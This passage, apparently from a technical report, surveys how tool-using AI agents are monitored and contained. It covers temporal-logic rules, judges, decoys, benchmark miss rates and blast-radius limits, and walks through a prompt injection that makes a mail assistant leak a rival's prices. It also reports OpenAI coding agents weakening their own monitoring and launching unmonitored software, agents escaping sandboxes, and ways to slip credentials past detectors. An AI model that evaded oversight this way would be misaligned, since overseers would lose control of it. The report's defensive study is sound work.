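One precaution is to limit what the judge reads. In Progent, the model that decides whether a policy might need updating sees the user's request and the agent's call, but not the result, which could contain an injection. This keeps text in the result from misleading the model, but it also prevents the model from using the result to understand an unusual but honest request.

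### Rules over the order of events

A harmful task may consist entirely of calls that are acceptable one at a time. Reading a confidential file is normal, and so is emailing a supplier, but doing the first and then the second may not be. A rule over order takes the earlier events into account. For the mail assistant, the company might write:

`external_send(r) → no earlier confidential_read, or approved(r) since the last confidential_read`

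Here *r* is the recipient and the arrow means "only if". The assistant may send a message outside the company only if it has read nothing confidential in the session, or if the user has approved that recipient since the last confidential read. To enforce this, the monitor records each confidential read and each approval, and checks the record whenever the assistant tries to send a message.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, express rules of this kind in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about time. One rule is □∀*a*.(destructive(*a*) → ◆approved(*a*)), which means that whenever an agent takes a destructive action *a*, that action must have been approved earlier. They ran existing monitoring software on recorded agent sessions to see which calls broke the rules. *AgentLTL* (2026) takes a similar approach,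 using one language both to check old records and to enforce rules on a running agent.

Temporal logic differs from AgentSpec partly in convenience. AgentSpec's conditions can receive the whole trajectory, so a programmer could write code that searches it for an earlier read. Temporal logic makes such rules shorter and easier to reuse because the monitoring software already handles "earlier" and "since".

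A rule's reliability depends on the record it checks. In one session that Kekatos and colleagues describe, an agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool whose name suggested it confirmed deletions, and then deleted something. The rule didn't flag the deletion because a confirmation came before it. This was a miss, since every session in that collection was an attack. The agent had called the confirmation tool itself, and nothing in the record showed that a person had agreed. An approval should count only if the harness recorded a real person giving it.

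Software can also make simple mistakes when translating tool calls into events such as "approval". The researchers' software initially treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but it also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. They corrected the error, but a similar one in a live monitor could disable a rule unnoticed. If a rule accepts any payee whose details appeared earlier in the session, an attacker can also get around it by planting those details in an email. The researchers prevented this by accepting details only from the lookup that should have produced them.

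### Baselines and decoys

A monitor can also learn an agent's normal behavior and flag departures from it. It might record how often the mail assistant searches the archive, whom it writes to and what it does after opening an attachment. If the assistant suddenly opens 200 old contracts at night, the monitor reports it. This method doesn't require a description of the attack in advance, and a company can use it with audit logs even when a vendor runs the agent.

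Honest work changes too. An employee preparing for a lawsuit may need 200 old contracts, and a careful attacker may take only one. Levine and colleagues therefore treat an anomaly as a lead for an investigator, and they don't think a jump in an agent's costs should trigger a security alert by itself. So a baseline is a weak basis for automatic blocking, but it can help people decide which sessions to examine first.

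Decoys need no definition of normal behaviour. A company can plant a fake password or a fake payroll file that has no use in any honest task, then raise an alarm if anyone touches it. Defenders have long used this trick against human intruders. *Optional Traps* (2026) studies decoys against attackers that are AI agents. It uses ordinary fake assets and a fake credential, without any hidden instructions, so that the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to prompts.

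*Caught in the Act(ivation)* describes a prototype in which the harness keeps the real credentials and the model sees only decoys. The agent can still do its work because the harness supplies the real credential when a tool needs it. If a decoy appears in the model's answer, a simple text search catches the leak. An attacker can ask for the credential in an encoded form that the search won't match, so the paper combines the search with other detectors. The design doesn't cover credentials in tool-call arguments, where agents often use them.

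An alarm from a well-placed decoy, such as a fake password, deserves attention even if there was no attacker, because the agent had no reason to access the decoy. But a decoy detects only misuse that involves it, so it would miss an assistant that leaks a real contract without using the fake password.

### What the monitor does next

A monitor in the harness can allow a call, block it, ask someone to confirm it, request a revised plan or end the session. After a prompt injection, it can ask the employee using the agent, who knows she never asked for a contract to be sent outside the company. After a jailbreak, the employee is the attacker, so the request should go to a manager or a security team. People stop reading these requests carefully if they receive too many, and an agent that needs confirmation for every call saves its user little work.

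The monitor can request a revised plan by returning an explanation instead of carrying out the call. The agent then tries another way to finish the task. Progent does this by default, so the agent in its example could still post the summary. This disrupts honest users the least, but an agent still under an attacker's influence may look for another way to do the same harm. Ending the session prevents that but leaves the work unfinished, so it makes more sense after the agent makes repeated attempts or touches a decoy than after one questionable search.

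A blocking monitor must approve an action before the harness carries it out, while an alerting monitor reports it and lets it proceed. Blocking can prevent harm, but every call has to wait for approval, and each false alarm stops somebody's work. Designers also have to decide whether calls go through when a blocking monitor crashes. If they do, an attacker has a reason to crash it, and if they don't, one fault can stop every agent in the company.

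An alerting monitor can take longer and examine the whole session, and a false alarm takes up only the reviewer's time, but the harm may have happened before the alert is raised. Where the monitor sits often determines whether it can block or only alert, since the harness can hold a call while an audit log normally records an action after the fact. Where both are possible, it makes sense to decide which actions to block by their consequences. Levine and colleagues suggest lighter controls for an agent that reads public documentation than for one that changes infrastructure or sends data outside the company. The mail assistant could run most searches with alerts only but wait for approval before sending anything outside the company.

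### Six harmless calls

Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to confirm Friday's delivery with a packaging supplier. An attacker has taken over the supplier's email account and hidden an instruction in its latest message for the assistant to include prices from a rival supplier's contract in its reply. The table shows how three monitors handle the assistant's calls: a set of general rules on call arguments, a judge that sees the employee's request and all the calls, and the earlier rule on the order of calls.

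| Call | Rules on arguments | Judge | Rule over order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the supplier's messages | Allow | Fits the request | Allow |
| 2. Open the latest message | Allow | Fits the request | Allow |
| 3. Search for the rival's contract | Allow; she may search all her mail | Doubtful | Allow |
| 4. Open the contract, marked confidential | Allow; she has access to it | More doubtful | Allow, and record a confidential read |
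| 5. Save a draft reply | Allow; drafts stay in the company | Suspicious if it reads the prices | Allow |
| 6. Send the draft to the supplier | Allow; the supplier is an approved contact | Last chance to object | Hold for approval |

Each call passes the rules on arguments because the employee could reasonably make it. The supplier is a familiar recipient, and the sixth call contains only the recipient and the draft's reference number, so checking its arguments doesn't reveal the prices. Searching the draft for the word "confidential" would also fail if the assistant copied only the figures. A task-specific policy like Progent's might block the third call, but only if it restricted the assistant to searches about the first supplier. For a vaguer request, such as "sort out the packaging order", the policy might well allow both searches.

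The judge could intervene earliest, at the third call, before the assistant has read anything confidential. But if the hidden instruction falsely states that the two companies have agreed to share prices, a judge that reads the message may be misled and fail to intervene. A judge given only the request and the calls would not be misled this way, though it might also flag an employee's legitimate request to compare two offers.

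The rule about the order of actions acts last, but it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. When the assistant tries to send the draft, the record shows that it has read confidential material without a later approval, so the harness holds the message and asks the employee. The request should tell her that the assistant opened the rival's contract, because if it only asked about writing to the supplier, it would look like the task she set. If she refuses, the message is blocked and the prices stay inside the company.

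The same rule would also interrupt her if she had the assistant read the contract and later in the session asked it to confirm the delivery, even if the reply contained no prices, because the monitor tracks the order of the calls but not whether information from one reached the other. It would miss the leak if nobody had marked the contract confidential, or if the assistant saved the prices in its notes and sent them in a later session. The company can fix the problem with saved notes by also marking as confidential anything the assistant writes after reading the contract, but this would cause more interruptions.

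### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

All these methods fail if the agent can switch them off. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring during routine work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The agent's credentials must therefore not allow it to change the monitor's code, settings, alert recipients or logs.

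This is harder with coding agents than with the mail assistant, because their job is to change code and settings, and the monitor may be part of the same project. A company can keep the monitor in a separate project under a separate account and require a person to approve changes to it. Telling the agent to leave the monitor alone is a much weaker protection, because an agent that misreads its instructions, or follows an attacker's, may ignore that one too.

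Monitoring also has to cover whatever the agent starts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has since instructed the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements. The second measure is sturdier because it doesn't depend on the reviewer recognising each attempt.

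An agent can also attack a monitor through the text the monitor reads. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' guidance tells organisations to treat a model's output as if it may contain exploits aimed at the monitors, and to have testers attack the monitors before relying on them. A judge should therefore have no tools beyond returning its verdict, and it shouldn't be the only check on a call that could do serious harm. Even if an attacker defeats every monitor around the mail assistant, the mail server still keeps its own log of what the assistant sent, as long as the assistant's token doesn't let it change that log.

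## How well do monitors catch tool misuse?

In most published tests, monitors catch between 70% and 99% of the misuse. But most of those tests use invented or recorded cases, and several of the monitors flag far more harmless activity than a company could review. Only a few figures come from monitors in daily use, and nearly all of those come from the companies that built the monitors.

### A high score with the wrong response

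Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, tested a monitor that examines the list of tool calls an agent plans to make before any of them runs. The monitor combines nine fixed rules, a scan of the arguments for things such as passwords, and a statistical risk score. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or returns it for revision. The researchers generated 428 cases from templates and kept 128 for the final test. The monitor flagged 97 of the 103 unsafe plans in that test and one of the 25 safe ones.

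Precision is the share of flagged plans that really were unsafe, here 97 of 98, or 99%. Recall is the share of unsafe plans that the monitor flagged, here 97 of 103, or 94%, which makes the miss rate 6%. The F1 score combines the two:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)`

A monitor gets a high F1 score only if both its precision and recall are high. Hossain and colleagues report an F1 of 0.949. Recalculating it from their own counts gives 0.965, a difference too small to matter much.

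The score is less impressive than it looks, because four-fifths of the test plans were unsafe. A monitor that flagged every plan would have perfect recall, 80% precision and an F1 of 0.89. One of the machine-learning models in the comparison had exactly those results.

The monitor chose the right one of its four responses in only 82 of 128 cases (64%). F1 counts an unsafe plan as caught if the monitor does anything other than allow it, so it doesn't distinguish between blocking the plan and asking about it. The 82 correct responses include 24 safe plans that the monitor allowed, so it gave the intended response to 58 of the 97 unsafe plans it caught. It seems to have referred the other 39 to the user or back to the agent when it should have blocked them. That difference matters most after a jailbreak, when the user is the attacker.

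The fixed rules alone achieved the same F1 but produced the right response only 37% of the time. The difference came from the risk score, which correctly changed 35 requests for confirmation into blocks.

The researchers wrote 200 harder cases without using the vocabulary of their rules, and the monitor's F1 dropped to 0.881. It stopped or questioned 16 of the 35 safe plans in that set and never asked for a revision, although 40 plans needed one. GPT-4o, judging the same cases, had an F1 of 0.956 and chose the right response 56% of the time, compared with 44% for the monitor. GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds per decision, while the monitor took 0.2 milliseconds.

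The monitor did worst on AgentHarm, the collection of openly malicious tasks, with an F1 of 0.591. Half of that test set is harmless, so flagging everything would have scored 0.667. Many of the harmful tasks use the same tools as their harmless counterparts, and the monitor was given the tools but not the user's request. Hossain and colleagues treat this as outside the monitor's purpose, but it is a serious gap for catching jailbreaks, where the request may be the clearest sign of what the user wants.

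Memory greatly improved the detection of attacks spread over several turns. When the monitor judged each turn alone, it caught none of the 95 critical turns in a set of test sessions. When it kept a record of sensitive data already read, permissions already used and earlier unsafe attempts, it caught all 95 and flagged none of the 25 legitimate sessions. This shows that memory can solve the problem, but because the monitor's designers wrote the sessions themselves, it is weak evidence of how often memory would do so in practice.

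### Formal rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested their temporal-logic rules on sessions that other researchers had recorded. The sessions came from AgentDojo's runs with GPT-4o and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each consist of several harmless-looking calls followed by a harmful one. Five general rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The team considers that acceptable for selecting sessions for human review, but not for blocking.

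Most of the false alarms occurred because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The rules require approval before a risky action, but the user speaks only once, at the start of each run. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, whether or not an attacker was behind it. In the banking tasks, where honest users also make payments, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

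More specific rules did better. A rule against any unapproved payment flagged 44% of harmless banking runs. Limiting the rule to payees absent from earlier account records reduced that figure to 24%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but the improvement also held across 700 runs with other models, where the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

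Recordings with real approvals might produce even better results. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 sessions from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that must ask before changing anything. They found that the user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of the sessions. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

The same researchers also measured when the warning came. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7% it fired only at that call, and in 29.9% it never fired. A monitor that blocks calls could in principle have stopped the first two groups, while one that only sends alerts could have helped only with the first. Even in that group, the median lead was a single tool call, which would rarely give a person time to read the alert.

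Results on a single test set also depend heavily on who writes the rules. On R-Judge, a public collection of agent sessions with safety labels, the five general rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe sessions, while Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught 86%. The monitor's published precision implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 16%, about the same as the general rules had. The two teams also translated the sessions into events differently, so the gap doesn't come only from the quality of the rules.

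### Alarms at the wrong moment

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used timing as the main measure. They built about 6,200 sessions, covering both dishonest users who split up a harmful task and injections through tool results. They tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them language models that rate how suspicious a session is.

The first test measured whether the monitors could tell harmful sessions from harmless ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor that read the whole session and judged the agent's latest action scored 0.95 on split-up tasks and 0.99 on injections. A monitor that read the same text but looked for a harmful purpose behind the tasks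 scored 0.96 on split-up tasks but only 0.52 on injections, presumably because the user's task in an injection is innocent. A company that tested the second monitor only against dishonest users would rate it as excellent and miss its failure on injections.

The researchers then checked whether the first alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it carried out the attacker's goal. In one of their sessions, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have no evidence behind it, and one at message 71 would be too late. For split-up tasks, the monitors that judged actions raised their first alarm within this window in only 33% to 50% of harmful sessions. Injections were easier to catch in time, and the best monitor's first alarm fell within the window in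 95% of them.

Almost all the badly timed alarms were early, so the monitors did not let most of the harm through. A blocking monitor that stops a harmful session too soon still prevents the harm. But a human reviewer might see only a preparatory step and dismiss the alert. In one of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined, nothing harmful had happened at all.

Pramod and colleagues also made altered copies of the harmful sessions, in which the agent refuses as soon as the harm becomes apparent. Most monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count those flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. But a company might want to know that an employee had tried to misuse the agent, in which case the alerts would be worth reviewing.

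Some companies rely on guard models, ready-made classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. The ones Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for prompt injection. Chen, Huang and colleagues created TraceSafe (2026) to examine how guard models perform on agents. According to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), TraceSafe evaluates existing guard models on complete sequences of tool calls, including risks that emerge only over several steps.

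### Wrong calls that look normal

A lightweight monitor may find nothing wrong with a harmful call that is well formed. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, and replaced one argument in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as another city or another patient's number. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the share of wrong results from 52.4% to 74.5%.

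Gurram's monitor uses simple rules and takes about seven millionths of a second per session. Its main rule stops the agent after a second failed tool call. That rule fired in 3.2% of 374 sessions with a corrupted argument and in 3.5% of the same tasks without one. It did not distinguish the two groups because the corrupted call ran without an error. The corrupted arguments were accidental mistakes rather than attacks, but a monitor that checks only for errors would also miss a hijacked mail assistant's message to an outsider, since that message is a valid call too.

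The study also shows that a monitor can appear to work simply by refusing often. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%, by one measure. But it refused to answer a third of the tasks, and refusing the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%. In a stricter check, its refusals were no better than random. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced false answers in every model that called tools. Evaluations of blocking monitors should include the same comparison, because a monitor that blocks enough calls will stop some attacks by chance.

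### What synthetic and replayed tests cannot show

People who write synthetic cases decide what misuse looks like, and they may unintentionally choose the kinds their monitor can recognise. Hossain and colleagues therefore describe their results on their own templates as upper bounds. In Pramod and colleagues' test, a single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's side of every session and most of the tool results, so a monitor might respond to patterns in that model's writing as well as to the misuse.

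Recordings of real test runs avoid some of this, but they don't show what the agent would have done after a block. It might have finished the user's task another way or tried another route to the attacker's goal. For the same reason, a false alarm on a recorded session doesn't show how much work the monitor would have disrupted.

Neither kind of test measures how common misuse is among ordinary calls, and that rate largely determines whether people can use the alerts. The attackers in these tests also can't adapt to the monitor, because their words were fixed before it ran.

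### Monitors in daily use

The most detailed public figures on a working monitor are for auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a classifier decides whether risky actions may go ahead so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the original test results, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds newer ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test.

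| Sample | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% false alarms | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed | Anthropic |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% missed | Anthropic, through a research vendor |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% missed, then 7% after changes | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
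| 128 ambiguous infrastructure tasks | 81% missed | Outside testers, reported by Machine Heart |

The 17% miss rate is the most informative of these figures because the actions really happened, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The agent took these actions without instructions while trying to help, and the miss rate for hijacked agents could be higher or lower.

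In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. A hijacked agent might be easier to catch in this respect, since the user usually hasn't said anything resembling permission for what the attacker wants.

The classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reasons about what the first flagged. The first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions. Adding the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

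Machine Heart's 81% figure comes from deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary work. It also partly reflects that auto mode doesn't send every kind of action to the classifier, so many of the risky changes never reached it. A classifier's miss rate therefore understates the whole system's if some harmful actions go unchecked.

Auto mode does compare well with the people it replaces. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one of each tester's routine permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment,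 but Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests. These figures are a reason to worry about monitors, such as Hossain and colleagues', that often ask for confirmation when they should block.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic found that including them made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions, probably because the agent's account of its actions influenced the verdict. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Both findings could be right. An overeager agent sincerely explains why its action is reasonable, which could mislead a monitor, while an agent that knows it is breaking a rule may write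 that down. Anthropic treats the two methods as complementary.

OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents. IT Brief Australia reports that over five months the company's monitor examined tens of millions of internal sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real session triggered an alert of the highest severity. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to investigate.

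OpenAI says the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others that they had not. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because employees could easily overlook the same subtle misuse that the monitor missed. The monitor also reviewed sessions after the agent had acted, although OpenAI hopes to make it fast enough to check actions beforehand.

### Ten harmful calls in a million

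Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor with a 5% miss rate catches 9.5 of the ten on average. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless calls, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alert, the company would need more than 100 people working full days to read them all. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 false alerts, which one or two people could handle.

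Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When an event is rare, even a small false-alarm rate applies to so many harmless cases that false alerts outnumber real ones. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless calls doesn't show this problem. The monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.97 in such a test but 0.002 on the company's actual calls. Pramod and colleagues therefore report how much misuse a monitor catches when it may flag at most 10% of harmless sessions, instead of F1. Even that limit is generous, since it would allow about 2,000 false alerts a day if the million calls came from 20,000 sessions of 50 calls each.

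False alarms also add up within a session when the monitor blocks calls. If each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of triggering a false alarm, a session of 50 harmless calls has about an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996⁵⁰).

| False-alarm rate per call | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | 50-call sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 0.2% | 18% |
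| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 0.5% |

The last column assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster in sessions with unusual work, so more sessions would have no false alarms and a few would be interrupted repeatedly. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, though it doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

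A false-alarm rate that would overwhelm a security team can be tolerable in a monitor that blocks calls. When auto mode blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. No one has to read 4,000 false alerts if agents deal with nearly all of them. But an isolated block may get no human attention, even though it might be the first sign of an attack.

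A company can also reduce false alerts by checking fewer calls. Suppose only 10,000 of the million calls send data outside the company or change something important, and all ten harmful calls are among them. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate that checks only those calls would produce about 100 false alerts, the same number as a monitor with a 0.01% rate that checks all million. But it would miss any harmful calls outside the selected group.

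### Attackers who adapt, and the case for layers

Published defences have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than in the tests their developers first reported.

Developers reply that a monitor doesn't have to stop every attack by itself. Hossain and colleagues describe theirs as one layer of a defence. Anthropic makes the same argument in more detail for auto mode, which also scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them. To succeed, an injection has to get past that scan, get the agent to follow it, and lead to an action that the classifier, which never sees the injected text, rates as safe and in line with the user's request.

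How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it catches attacks the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that defeat both, so multiplying the miss rates usually underestimates how many get through.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much a second layer of defence can add. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when Anthropic's newest models ran without it. The monitor's effect is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model ran with full access and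 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. However, the testers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who practised against the reviewer would probably succeed more often.

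## What limits the damage when detection is late or fails?

Even a good monitor misses some attacks and detects others late. The damage then depends on how fast the agent can act, how long it can continue and how much it can reach. Permissions, caps and delays reduce all three even when the monitor detects nothing, but each also makes the agent less useful.

### How much harm fits into the window

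The exposure window, *W*, is the sum of three delays:

`W = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop`

If the agent completes *r* harmful actions a minute and a hard cap *C* limits the total, the number it completes is:

`N = min(r × W, C)`

The cap may be a deliberate limit, such as a quota of messages, or simply the number of records the agent can reach.

Suppose an attacker hijacks a customer-service agent and makes it email customer records to an outsider, one record per message and 30 messages a minute. A monitor raises an alert after five minutes, an analyst takes eight minutes to decide that the alert is real, and revoking the agent's access takes two more. In those 15 minutes, 450 records leak. If the agent can send only 20 messages before a person renews its allowance, 20 records leak. If the mail server holds every outgoing message for 20 minutes and the responders delete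 the queued messages, none leak.

A hold of *H* minutes still helps when it is shorter than the window, because the messages from the last *H* minutes are still in the queue when the responders act. Only *r* × (*W* − *H*) messages get out. With a ten-minute hold, 150 records would get out.

Faster detection alone may not limit the loss enough. Even if the monitor raised its alert instantly, the analyst's decision and the revocation would still take ten minutes, and 300 records would leak. If the monitor never raised an alert, nobody would empty the queue, and only the cap would limit the loss. The cap also has to count records rather than messages, because one message could carry the whole customer list as an attachment.

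Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They propose that companies measure "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it, and use the result to decide when automatic containment should replace human review.

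### From a search to stolen secrets in five minutes

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets, the passwords programs use to sign in to other services. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that in one case, an agent found a secret in public code, signed in to the victim's cloud account as the application, and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service that stores passwords and keys, five minutes after the search began. Some requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but the agent succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

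Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that a security team could meet a five-minute target for acknowledging alerts and still start its investigation after the data was gone. The article cautions that data loss this fast was observed in a single case and is not typical. Help Net Security attributes the case to ARTEX, an open-source program for automated security testing, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

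The agent in this case belonged to the attacker, so nobody had jailbroken it. But a hijacked agent can presumably work just as fast, and it could skip the search because it already has valid credentials.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* reports another fast attack, described by Microsoft, in which intruders queried an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after their first detected activity. An AI tool assisted with parts of the attack, though the evidence doesn't show that it ran all of it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a slower attack, in which a group aligned with the Chinese state took just under three hours to go from initial targeting to privileged access. People can interrupt a three-hour attack, but little besides automatic responses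 and existing limits can contain a five-minute one.

### Tracing what one agent can reach

A company can work out an agent's blast radius by tracing permissions outward from it. It lists everything the agent can read, change or send with its own credentials. For each item, it asks whether an attacker could use it to gain something new, such as a stored password or control over a file that another agent reads. It adds whatever it finds and repeats the question until the list stops growing. For the customer-service agent, the result might be:

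| Round | What the attacker can newly reach | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 customer records, refunds of up to $50 each, and the staff notes | The agent's own permissions |
| 2 | The contract archive | A password that someone pasted into the notes |
| 2 | The finance agent | It reads the notes, which the customer-service agent can edit |
| 3 | Payments to suppliers | The finance agent's permissions |

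Supplier payments are within the blast radius even though the company never gave its customer-service agent a payment tool. Anyone who finds the password can use it, but the customer-service agent can affect payments only if the finance agent obeys text planted in the notes. A cautious company would include both in the blast radius, which covers everything that could happen.

The trace also shows which links to cut. Moving the password out of the notes and changing it has almost no downside. Making the notes read-only for the customer-service agent would protect the payments, but the agent could no longer record what it had promised a customer.

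Default settings can create such links. In October 2026, the security company Zenity reported that one compromised agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, could reach the others in the same account and region. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, an attacker could obtain an agent's temporary credentials with a single prompt. Those credentials' default permissions then gave access to other agents' source code, user sessions and stored conversations.

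Zenity told AWS about the problem in December 2025. By February 2026, AWS had changed how AgentCore supplied credentials to its agents, which closed the route Zenity had used to steal them. But the excessive permissions remained until at least September, when AWS addressed them. For those seven months or more, an attacker who found a different way to take over an agent might still have used those permissions to reach neighbouring agents.

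Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had also found that AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically created roles with very broad permissions. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, these roles let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory. Broad defaults let a developer get an agent working without writing any permissions, but the developer may never learn what else the agent can reach.

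### Narrower permissions and shorter-lived credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. This works most reliably when the system that holds the data enforces it. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which sales and finance employees share an agent. Each request includes information about the employee who made it, and the database returns only the records that employee's department may see.

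An injection can change what this agent requests, but the database will return only data the current employee may see. The injection can still leak any of that data, so the design works only as well as the company's existing permissions. AWS also notes that its filter for document searches runs in the application, and it recommends separate document collections where a company needs stricter isolation.

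A data store can refuse a request without anyone knowing why the agent made it. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a software vendor whose account legitimately reads thousands of one customer's engineering drawings overnight, then requests a single drawing that belongs to another customer. A monitor looking for unusual volume would probably miss one more file. A file service that enforces the limits of the vendor's assignment would refuse the request, whether the vendor had made a mistake, had its password stolen or run a hijacked agent.

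The drawback is that someone has to predict which permissions each task will require. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent fails partway through legitimate tasks, and frustrated staff may then grant permissions so broad that they never need changing.

A credential that expires soon after the task it was issued for limits how long a thief can use it. Many credentials last far longer. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials that were valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Even a token that lasts only an hour would not prevent a five-minute theft, and expiry achieves little if the attacker can request another token. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack on a company's Azure cloud account in which one compromised identity obtained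 five tokens. Short-lived credentials can also interrupt long tasks, and a fault in the service that issues them can stop every agent that depends on it.

The company can go further by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach. McKerchar recommends that a separate program hold the credential and make each call from a fixed template, so the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters. A hijacked agent then can't steal the credential, although it can still misuse the tool. The agent also can't improvise, because somebody must define every integration in advance. McKerchar therefore suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive integrations, such as payments.

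### Sandboxes and outbound traffic

A sandbox limits the files, programs and network connections available to an agent's process. A sandboxed coding agent might be able to edit one project but not read passwords elsewhere on the developer's computer. McKerchar finds that most harnesses offer a sandbox but often leave it switched off. Agents have escaped from sandboxes, sometimes because they couldn't finish the task inside. McKerchar prefers remote environments, which separate the agent from the user's machine more strongly.

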